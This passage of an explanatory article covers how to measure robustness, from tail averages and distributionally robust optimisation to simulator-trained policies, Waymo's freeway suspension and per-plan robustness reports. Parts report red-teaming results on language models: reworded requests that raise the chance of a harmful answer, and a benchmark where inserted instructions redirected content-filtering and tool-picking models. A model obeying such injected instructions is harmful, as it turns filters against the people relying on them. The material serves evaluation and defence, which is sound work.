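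Finding one failure sets a minimum for the failure probability, if the tester can calculate how likely that exact case is. On the ten-segment route, finding the pattern in which every segment runs late proves that the failure probability is at least 1/1,024, though the true figure is 56/1,024. The probability that a language model gives a particular harmful answer also sets a minimum, but that minimum is often too small to be useful. Jones and colleagues warn that optimised searches can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice and can also miss behaviour that will occur.

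Proof that a failure exists may be enough when someone can reproduce it. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million tries. They tried 25 rewordings, and the worst had an estimated 19% chance of getting a harmful answer. The first figure is relevant to people who happen to use the original wording, but someone who has found the worst rewording can expect a harmful answer about one time in five.

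The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because the search did not draw its trials from the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. Ten thousand failed attacks therefore don't bound the failure probability at 3 in 10,000.

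## Measures between the average and the worst case

A failure probability measures how often the loss exceeds a limit, but not by how much. The average and worst-case losses do depend on the size of the loss, but a rare disaster may barely raise the average, and the worst case is the same whether the disaster is rare or common. Several measures lie between the average and the worst case.

### Five measures of one distribution

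Suppose a system is subject to 1,000 equally likely perturbations. The loss is 1 under 989 of them, 100 under ten and 10,000 under the last one.

- The average is (989 + 1,000 + 10,000)/1,000, or about 12.
- The 99th percentile is the lowest cost that at least 99% of perturbations stay within. Only 98.9% of them cost 1, so the percentile is 100.
- The tail average of the worst 1%, which statisticians call conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean over the ten costliest perturbations. It is (10,000 + 9 × 100)/10, or 1,090.
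- The root mean square is the square root of the average squared cost, or 316.
- The maximum is 10,000.

The table shows how each measure responds if the costliest perturbation gets worse, or if the ten middling ones do.

| Measure | Original | Costliest one rises to 1,000,000 | Ten middling ones rise to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 | 1,002 | 21 |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
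| Tail average, worst 1% | 1,090 | 100,090 | 1,900 |
| Root mean square | 316 | 31,623 | 332 |
| Maximum | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The size of losses beyond the 99% mark does not affect the percentile, so the worst loss can become a hundred times larger without changing it. The percentile can also jump when the loss from a single perturbation changes. If one of the ten middling perturbations caused a loss of 1 instead of 100, exactly 99% of perturbations would cause a loss of 1, and the percentile would fall from 100 to 1. The tail average would stay at 1,090, because only nine of those ten are among the worst 1%.

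The middling perturbations barely affect the root mean square, since a single outcome contributes 99.9% of the mean square. The maximum depends only on that outcome, and would still be 10,000 if half of all perturbations produced that value.

Each change alters the average and the tail average by about the same proportion. But an average of 12 could also come from a system whose cost is always about 12, whereas a tail average of 1,090 shows that some outcomes have very high costs. The tail average is hard to estimate from random draws. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing the highest-cost perturbation, and the estimated tail average is then at most 100. Importance sampling can help if the tester knows roughly where the high costs are.

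### The tail average as a limited adversary

The tail average is also the result of a contest. Suppose an adversary may change how likely each perturbation is, but can't make any of them more than a hundred times as likely as before. Each perturbation starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the adversary can raise it to at most 1 in 10. The best choice is to put 1 in 10 on each of the ten costliest and nothing on the rest, which gives an average of 1,090. In general, the tail average of the worst share α is

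CVaR = max E_Q[J(δ)], over all distributions Q with Q(δ) ≤ P(δ)/α for every δ.

Changing the cap turns ordinary noise into a full adversary by degrees:

| Highest allowed increase in probability | Share of outcomes averaged | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 12 |
| 10 times | Worst 10% | 111 |
| 100 times | Worst 1% | 1,090 |
| 1,000 times | Worst 0.1% | 10,000 |

This helps when perturbations are partly selected but nobody fully controls them. Suppose someone tries 100 random perturbations and uses the worst. This makes no perturbation more than 100 times as likely, so the expected loss can't exceed 1,090. The actual figure is about 1,010.

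Reweighting, like a Kullback–Leibler set, can't include a perturbation that the noise never produces. In high dimensions, the cap may also have to be enormous to approach the worst case. If the noise has a fixed length and a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, and the loss is linear, even the worst millionth of draws average only about 5% of the worst possible effect. A tail average over the worst 1% is then almost useless as a guide to a gradient attack.

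### Norms from 2021, tolerances from 2022

Machine-learning researchers had mostly treated random and worst-case robustness as separate subjects. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, joined them with a family of norms:

‖J‖_q = (E[J(δ)^q])^(1/q)

With q = 1 the norm is the average, with q = 2 it is the root mean square, and as q goes to infinity it approaches the maximum. In the example, the norm is 1,000 at q = 3, about 5,000 at q = 10 and 9,300 at q = 100. Rice and colleagues argued that people usually want something between the average and the worst case. With Gaussian noise, the worst case isn't meaningful because the noise has no largest value. The average can miss small but non-negligible regions of high loss.

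Plain sampling estimates these norms badly when q is large, because the highest costs dominate the result. If 1,000 draws miss the costliest perturbation, the estimate for q = 10 comes out at around 60 instead of 5,000. Rice and colleagues therefore change the sampling gradually:

1. Start with ordinary draws from the noise.
2. Raise a number t from 0 to q in small steps, and at each step draw a perturbation with probability proportional to its original probability times J(δ)^t. High costs become more and more common.
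3. Take the geometric mean of all the costs along the way, which converges on the norm.

When the loss is smooth, the sampler can use its gradient to move efficiently. On image classifiers, this gave far better estimates than plain sampling. However, the sampler still has to find the region where the loss is high, and gradients don't help it find an isolated spike.

A year later, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, objected that q has no clear meaning for a user. Nobody can easily say what robustness at q = 10 guarantees. They proposed a tolerance ρ instead, the share of perturbations that the test may ignore:

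u(ρ) = the smallest u for which P(J(δ) > u) ≤ ρ.

This measure is a percentile. When ρ = 1%, an image counts as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than 1% of its perturbed copies. With 1,000 copies, an image with 10 wrong labels would pass and one with 11 would fail. Lowering ρ toward zero makes the test stricter, but raising it doesn't turn the measure into the average. At ρ = 50% the measure is the median, which is 1 in the example.

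Training for this tolerance takes less computation than training against attacks, and on small colour photographs it beat the other methods by six percentage points when the test was robustness to 99% of perturbations. Robey and colleagues also prove that in the high-dimensional settings they analyse, such a classifier can be as accurate on clean data as the best possible one, whereas a classifier trained for the worst case can't. The geometry of random directions makes this plausible, because nearly all the harmful perturbations fit into a tiny share of the total. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against an attacker, who will choose perturbations from the share that the test leaves out.

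### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All of these measures need a noise distribution P, and testers often have to guess it. The estimator that Wang and colleagues released in November 2025 replaces the single guess with a set of admissible distributions, and reports the lowest chance of a correct answer under any of them:

robustness = inf P_ω(correct answer), over all admissible distributions ω.

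If a loss above 50 counts as a failure in the 1,000-outcome example, eleven perturbations fail and the system is right 98.9% of the time under the original noise. If the admissible distributions may make any perturbation up to ten times as likely, the failure probability rises to 11% and the robustness falls to 89%. If every distribution is admissible, including one that always produces a failing perturbation, the robustness is zero, as in a worst-case test. The paper proves this ordering in general. It also proves that letting the noise depend on the input, as when a camera is noisier in dark parts of a picture, can lower robustness further but cannot raise it.

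The estimator searches for the worst distribution by training a mixture of Gaussian distributions to push images toward wrong labels. On three sets of photographs and four kinds of network, robustness was lower under this mixture than under the usual noise distributions. But a finite mixture can't represent every distribution, and training may not find the worst mixture, so the true minimum could be lower.

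Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same idea to make decisions. It picks the decision with the lowest worst-case average:

minimise over x: max E_Q[J(x, δ)], over all distributions Q within a distance ε of the nominal one.

Here x is the decision, for example a policy, and the nominal distribution is the designer's best guess. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, show that for small ε the worst-case average is approximately

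average cost + g(ε) · S.

The function g depends only on how the designer measures distance, and is often simply ε. S is the worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the average rises as the probabilities begin to differ from the assumed ones. So the method is a compromise between a low average and a low sensitivity.

What S measures depends on the distance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) derived formulas for the common distances in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*. The table applies some of these formulas to the 1,000 outcomes, with total variation defined as before.

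| What limits the adversary | Sensitivity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Highest cost minus lowest | 9,999 |
| Kullback–Leibler and similar divergences | Proportional to the standard deviation | 316 (standard deviation) |
| A small percentage rise in any probability | Average minus lowest cost | 11 |
| A small weight on the worst 1% | Tail average minus average | 1,078 |

The units differ between rows, so the numbers can only be used to compare decisions within a row. The third row is the tail-average adversary with a cap just above one. If no probability may rise by more than 10%, the adversary takes weight from the best outcomes and spreads it proportionally over the others, which raises the average only from 12.0 to 13.1. A designer who protects against this adversary mostly controls how far the average lies above the best outcome. Gotoh and colleagues warn that this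 protection can lengthen the tail of bad outcomes, and that a decision that is robust for one set can be less robust for another than the decision made without protection.

For the same kind of adversary, the sensitivity of a tail average is the tail average minus the percentile, here 1,090 − 100 = 990. Raising the cap by 10%, from 100 to 110, therefore adds 99 to the tail average.

An alternative system whose cost is always 15 costs 3 more on average than the original, but its sensitivity is zero. Under total variation, the original system's worst average is 12 + 9,999ε, which exceeds 15 once ε is above about 0.0003. The assumed probability of the costliest perturbation is 1 in 1,000, so the original is the better choice only for a designer who is sure that the true probability is below about 1.3 in 1,000, which few data sets can establish.

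When there are many possible decisions, Gotoh and colleagues suggest solving the problem for a range of ε and plotting average loss against sensitivity. The solutions form a frontier on which neither can improve much unless the other gets worse, and the designer chooses a point on it. Two common ways to choose ε leave out this trade-off. One makes the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, regardless of how much the errors would affect the result. The other picks the ε with the best average on held-out data, and that ε may be zero even when the decision is fragile.

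### What protection costs

The main objection to worst-case criteria is that protection lowers average performance, because it reduces performance even in the great majority of runs, where nothing goes wrong.

An old way to make worst-case planning less conservative is to limit how many things are assumed to go wrong together. In 2004 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed setting a budget Γ and requiring the plan to work whenever up to Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values. If n numbers vary independently and symmetrically within their limits, the chance that such a plan fails is at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

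On the ten-segment route, a budget of 5 means allowing 25 minutes. The formula bounds the chance of arriving late at 29%, though the true figure was 5.5%. To push the bound below 1%, the traveller would need a budget of almost 10, which is hardly better than planning for the full worst case. With 100 segments, however, a budget of 31 is enough, because independent delays partly cancel. The traveller then adds 31 minutes to the predicted time instead of 100. The formula doesn't hold if rain delays every segment at once.

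A betting game from Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, shows how quickly the price can rise. A player sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and may bet that the next ten will have more heads, or fewer. A correct bet wins 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. The player assumes a fair coin, but plans for an adversary who can shift the next count by up to ε heads on average. Working through the rules gives these expected profits over ten rounds:

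| ε | Bets when the count is | Fair coin | Coin with 80% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–4 or 6–10 | 3.54 | −1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0–2 or 8–10 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0–1 or 9–10 | 0.21 | 1.51 |
| 2 | Never | 0 | 0 |

Even the mildest protection reduces the profit from a fair coin by 72%. With ε = 2, the player never bets and so can't lose.

In feedback control, the performance lost by protecting against worst-case disturbances depends on the system being controlled. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, study controllers that face ordinary noise plus a limited adversarial push. When the controller can measure the whole state, they bound the performance lost under ordinary noise from above and below. Both bounds grow as 1/γ⁴, where γ is the limit on the worst-case gain, so halving γ multiplies them by 16. The loss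 is small if the actuators can easily move every part of the state and large if disturbances strongly excite some part of it. In simulations, poor actuators and poor sensors together increased the loss further.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* lets an adversary choose a noise distribution close to a nominal Gaussian one. The worst choice is also Gaussian, with the same mean of zero but more variance. A designer can therefore get much of the protection by assuming somewhat larger noise and solving the ordinary LQG problem. In the paper's experiments, the robust policy lost virtually nothing when the nominal distribution was right. The adversary can change only the noise, so the analysis does not cover other errors, such as an actuator that is stronger than expected.

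### When the exchange is worthwhile

Suppose protection adds a to the cost in normal conditions and saves b in bad ones. If bad conditions have probability p, protection lowers the expected cost when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·a, or

p > a/(a + b).

Hafsi and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for linear systems with quadratic costs. They compared robust and nominal controllers on ten random systems of each size, and used each controller's highest cost over a grid of perturbations as its worst-case cost. The values in the last column are calculated with the formula.

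| State dimensions | Protection | Change in worst cost | Change in nominal cost | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Strong | −0.227 | +0.090 | 28% |
| 5 | Moderate | −0.140 | +0.014 | 9% |
| 10 | Strong | −0.310 | +0.017 | 5% |
| 50 | Strong | −0.482 | +0.060 | 11% |
| 50 | Mild | −0.103 | 0.000 | About 0 |

The worst cost fell in every system. In five dimensions, strong protection lowers the expected cost if the worst perturbation on the grid occurs more than about 28% of the time, which is a high frequency for a worst case. For moderate protection, the threshold is only 9%. Moving from moderate to strong protection is harder to justify, because it reduces the cost by another 0.087 in the worst case but adds 0.076 in normal conditions. It therefore helps only if the worst perturbation occurs more than 47% of the time. In 50 dimensions, mild protection adds no measurable cost in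 normal conditions, so there is little reason not to use it.

These thresholds are rough. They assume that conditions are either nominal or at their worst, although protection may also help in between, and that the same perturbation is worst for both controllers. Ten systems per size is also a small sample, and in ten dimensions the 0.017 rise in nominal cost is smaller than its reported margin of error.

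The formula also assumes that the expected cost is what matters, which isn't true for a firm that would go bankrupt after a single loss of 10,000. If an opponent can create the bad conditions at will, p may be close to 1, which is well above even the 47% threshold.

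## Testing and reporting on a deployed model

The probability of a harmful perturbation depends on how it arises. It may come from electrical noise in a sensor, which nobody chooses, or an attacker may choose it. Ordinary processes, such as training a policy or ranking plans, can also favour harmful errors without anyone intending it.

If nobody is choosing the perturbation, a random test is the right starting point, provided the draws resemble real conditions. Recordings from the actual sensors are better than independent noise on each reading, because they preserve the correlations between readings. Sometimes there are too few recordings to estimate a distribution, and testers can give only a plausible range. For such cases, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, use a worst-case calculation without assuming an adversary.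 In their example, a doctor chooses a treatment for a patient whose cholesterol reading may be off. The doctor sets the range of possible readings, and the method selects the treatment with the best result at the worst reading in that range. They warn that too narrow a range makes a decision look safer than it is.

To test a model against an attacker, the tester has to search for perturbations that make it fail, and the search should cover the changes the attacker could make. For example, someone who can edit a web page that an agent reads usually can't alter the agent's weights. The attacker's access to the model also matters, because an attacker who can't see its gradients may find much less than a tester who can.

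### How training finds a simulator's errors

Companies often train a policy in a learned simulator, a model that predicts the result of each action from past records, because mistakes there have no real-world consequences. *Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) studies this approach for supply-chain decisions. A simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about actions that rarely appear in the records. The policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so a small error can do a lot of damage if it changes which action ranks first.

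Suppose a common action has a true reward of 10 and a rare one has a true reward of 8. The simulator's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the common action and 3 for the rare one. If the rare action makes up 1% of the records, the simulator's average error over the records is only about 0.1. But the rare action has a 25% chance of looking better than the common one. When it does, its predicted reward averages about 11.8, which is 3.8 too high.

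With ten such rare actions, the chance that at least one looks better than the common action is about 95%. Training tries many actions and keeps the ones with high predictions, so it selects for overestimates. The simulator also makes the same error whenever the same situation recurs, so the policy keeps choosing the worse action.

Sim2Act uses a second model to put more weight on the cases that the simulator predicts worst, then trains the simulator to reduce those errors. It also trains the policy on groups of slightly altered states, where the policy learns to prefer actions that do better than their group's average.

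On the largest of three datasets, Sim2Act's simulator had the same average accuracy as its predecessor, 93.5%, but reweighting the errors still cut the loss of profit under perturbation from 6.9% to 4.8%. Under Gaussian noise, the older method's average score fell by about 6%, while its average over the worst 5% of runs fell by 21%, from 0.67 to 0.53. Sim2Act's average score barely changed under the same noise, and its average over the worst 5% of runs was 0.61.

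These results support the claim that average accuracy is a poor guide to decisions. They are weaker evidence that Sim2Act repairs errors on rare actions. The reweighting gives more weight to large errors whether or not they change a ranking, and the accuracy gains that Cao and colleagues highlight are for frequent actions. Their noise also may not resemble the errors a policy would encounter in a real supply chain.

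A tester can check for this kind of selection by measuring errors on the actions the finished policy chooses, instead of on all the records. One way is to score the policy with a second simulator trained on separate records. In the example, the second simulator's prediction for the rare action would average 8, because its errors are unrelated to the policy's choice of that action. This check would not reveal errors that both simulators share, such as those caused by an unrecorded cost, so small trials in the real system are still useful.

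Assuming the worst about every uncertain action would also protect the policy, but Cao and colleagues object that it makes policies too conservative. In the example, it would correctly rule out the rare action but could also rule out an action with a true reward of 12.

### Reworded prompts and chosen edits

Most people phrase their requests to a language model without knowing its weaknesses. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (February 2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of each question. The versions differed in wording, the examples included in the prompt, stray characters, and how much randomness the model used when answering. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

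Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. No kind of change did much more harm than the others, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the changes act as arbitrary noise and that models become robust to them as they master a task.

The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy, and they gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a review for 81% to 94% of reviews. If errors had been independent, a model with 96% accuracy would have got all 24 versions right for only 38% of reviews, so the errors must cluster on a small number of reviews.

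The same figures also serve as a small worst-case test. When answers to a two-way question disagree, at least one is wrong, so someone who could pick the worst of the 24 versions would get a wrong answer on at least 6% to 19% of reviews, compared with 3% to 5% for a version picked at random.

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in October that tests decision models with deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. These models return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of written text, and companies use them for jobs such as filtering content and picking tools for an agent. *DecisionRobust* used the output probabilities of one model, Jev, to search for changes to its inputs, then tested five other models on the same 10,093 altered inputs. Each decision usually had seven or eight altered versions, and an attack succeeded if any of them turned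 a right answer into a wrong one.

By this count, the attacks succeeded on 69.7% of the decisions that Jev had originally got right. But an edit can change the right answer, for example by removing the word "not", so a model that changes its answer may be correct. Lan and colleagues therefore had two other language models answer each altered task without seeing the original answer, and counted an attack only if both still gave that answer. The success rate fell to 36.6% overall, and from 98% to 20% on multiple-choice questions about negated statements.

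The check can also discard valid attacks that happen to fool one of the checking models. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

The benchmark also includes prompt injection, which means adding instructions to the material the model reads in an attempt to redirect it. The table gives the percentage of originally correct decisions that each kind of attack made wrong.

| Model | Text edits, after the label check | Inserted instructions |
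|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 64.6% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 86.3% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| KEV | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 47.9% |
| Jev | 36.6% | 54.4% |

The two models that best resisted text edits were the most vulnerable to inserted instructions. Lan and colleagues found similar reversals when they tested selected attacks on 30 text configurations and 17 vision configurations. The text model least affected by edits made errors on 11.4% of them, but gave the attacker's chosen answer for 55.3% of the inserted instructions. Most of these attacks had already fooled several models, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in use.

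The ranking of models by robustness also changes with the task. Of five vision models, StandardOne-8B was the most affected by ordinary image damage, such as blur and compression, on four datasets and the least affected on the fifth, which contains financial tables.

### Why the two evaluations gave different results

Models that perform a task well can differ in how robust they are to edits. On short film reviews, Jev labelled almost all of the 50 examples correctly, yet chosen edits that passed the label check changed 73.5% of its correct multiple-choice answers. For the other five models, the figure was between 17% and 39%. The models in the February study were also very good at labelling film reviews, but they rarely changed their answers.

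The main difference is that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues fixed their 24 versions in advance, while the search in DecisionRobust used Jev's own outputs to decide what to alter. A model can answer correctly under nearly all ordinary wordings and still fail on a few that a search could find. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusion may not extend to strong attacks or tool use, and they tested no closed models.

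The models and tasks also differ between the two studies, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the search. DecisionRobust offers a more direct comparison. On Jev, chosen edits succeeded more often than plain paraphrases in all 16 groups of tasks, though the paraphrases were limited to four tries per decision.

The February result is more relevant to an assistant that answers ordinary customers, and the October result is more relevant to a filter that spammers are trying to get past. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness because it will improve along with performance, which is reasonable advice for the assistant but risky for the filter.

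### Agents with disturbed parameters

In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, defined robustness to pruning, rounding and similar disturbances for agents built on language models. Let R(δ) be the agent's expected return under a perturbation δ, where a higher return is better. Let R̄ be the mean return over perturbations drawn from a stated distribution within radius ε. The agent is probabilistically robust if

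P(R(δ) ≥ R̄ − s) ≥ 1 − β.

The return may fall more than s below the mean in at most a fraction β of randomly drawn perturbations. With s = 5 percentage points and β = 1%, an agent that averages 60% success must reach 55% or more under at least 99% of perturbations. The stricter uniform version requires at least 55% under every perturbation within the radius. Wang and colleagues consider the uniform version too restrictive in practice and aim for the probabilistic one.

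Both versions measure the shortfall from the mean return under perturbation, not from the undisturbed return. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks when undisturbed, but exactly 5% under every perturbation, would satisfy both with s = 0. A report should therefore give the undisturbed return and R̄ alongside s and β.

Pruning 20% of the channels in one type of layer nearly wiped out an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Models usually tolerate pruning much better when they answer single questions. An agent must produce many actions in a strict format, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Testing a compressed model on single questions can therefore be misleading about how well it will perform as an agent.

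A company that has already chosen its compression method can test the compressed agent directly, so it doesn't need a distribution. The definition is more useful when the disturbance is unknown, for example when customers will run the model on their own hardware.

### Waymo's crash rate and its freeway suspension

Waymo's safety data through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles driven by its driverless cars. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance.

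On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, but its cars kept driving on other streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

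The 82% figure is strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it covers. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and 841 crashes is far too many to attribute to chance. But the comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. It also counts only injuries, so a car that enters a closure and hits nobody doesn't affect the figure.

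Including freeways might not have revealed the problem either. Suppose 1% of the miles had been on freeways and injury crashes were ten times as frequent there. The overall rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, which is still 81% below the human rate of 3.77.

The suspension shows that the cars could fail in a specific, recognisable situation. The DMV said the incursions continued despite corrective steps taken after similar incidents in May. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California this year.

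The incidents don't give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly. They also don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways overall. For estimating how often the failure occurs, the three cars that entered one closure are closer to one trial than to three, because cars with similar software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones and signs.

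A test of the fix should count the closures the cars encounter, since more miles on ordinary streets would not test it. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would also have to vary as real ones do.

### A robustness report for each plan

In June 2026, Hu proposed that planning software for fields such as logistics and energy should attach a short robustness report to every plan. The report would give the plan's failure probability, the smallest perturbation that breaks it, a certified radius (a size of perturbation up to which the software can prove that the plan still works), and one to three fallback plans that are nearly as good.

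The certified radius for the ten-segment route is half a minute per segment, because ten delays of at most that length never make the trip longer than 25 minutes.

The failure probability is 5.5% if the segments are independent and 50% if rain delays them all together, so the report has to state which assumption it uses. Actual delays reach one minute, twice the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover ordinary traffic.

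The smallest breaking perturbation matches the certified radius here because the trip time is a simple sum. In a harder problem, the software might prove the plan safe up to 0.3, while the smallest failure it finds is at 0.8. The true breaking point would lie between the two, and the report should give both numbers.

Both figures also depend on how the report measures size:

| Measure of size | Largest safe value | A perturbation that breaks the plan |
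|---|---|---|
| Longest delay on any segment | 30 seconds | 31 seconds on every segment |
| Total delay | 5 minutes | 5 minutes and 1 second, split in any way |
| Number of segments one minute late, with the rest on time | 5 | 6 late segments |

The first measure is appropriate when traffic is heavy across the whole city, and the last when someone can block a few roads. A fallback plan is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. For example, a second route doesn't help on rainy days if rain delays both routes.

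Hu's proposal is a position paper without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such reports would improve decisions. Hu suggests finding out by comparing the stated probabilities with how often plans fail. Hu also accepts that software with limited time will prove some of the figures and only estimate others.

The proposal would be harder to apply to a language model. There is no agreed way to measure the size of every rewording that keeps a request's meaning, so there is usually no radius to certify. A report on such a model should leave the entry for a certified radius blank instead of filling it with the result of an attack.

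### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How often will ordinary conditions cause a failure? | Random draws from recorded conditions | Failure probability, with a confidence limit |
| How bad are the rare failures? | More draws, or importance sampling | Tail average |
| Can an attacker cause a failure? | A search with the attacker's access | Found worst case, and the effort it took |
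| Is every perturbation in the set safe? | A proof | Certified radius |
| Does the policy exploit a simulator's errors? | Separate data or real trials of the chosen actions | Predicted and actual reward |
| Has a fix worked? | Varied versions of the situation that caused the failure | Failure rate in that situation |

A report can mislead by comparing perturbations of different sizes. In DecisionRobust, after the label check, ordinary image damage made StandardOne-8B fail on 47% of its correct decisions, while optimised image attacks did so on 6%. These figures don't show that random damage is worse than the worst case, because the attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, and Lan and colleagues had optimised them against three other models. Each question also had 25 damaged images, with no shared size limit, but only one attacked image, and a single failure was enough to count.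 A fair comparison would use the same size limit and number of tries for both, and would optimise the attack against the model under test.

Another error is to treat the worst result found by an attack search as an upper limit on the model's vulnerability. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes how Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks. Measured accuracy fell for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. If a search succeeds on 12% of inputs, testers should report that as the success rate of the attacks they used, not claim that at most 12% of inputs are vulnerable.

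An average over different conditions can hide poor performance under one of them. A classifier with 70% accuracy under four kinds of image change and 10% under a fifth averages 58%. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading image classifiers across several kinds of perturbation. Testers should report results for each condition separately, and combine them only with weights that reflect how often each condition occurs in use.
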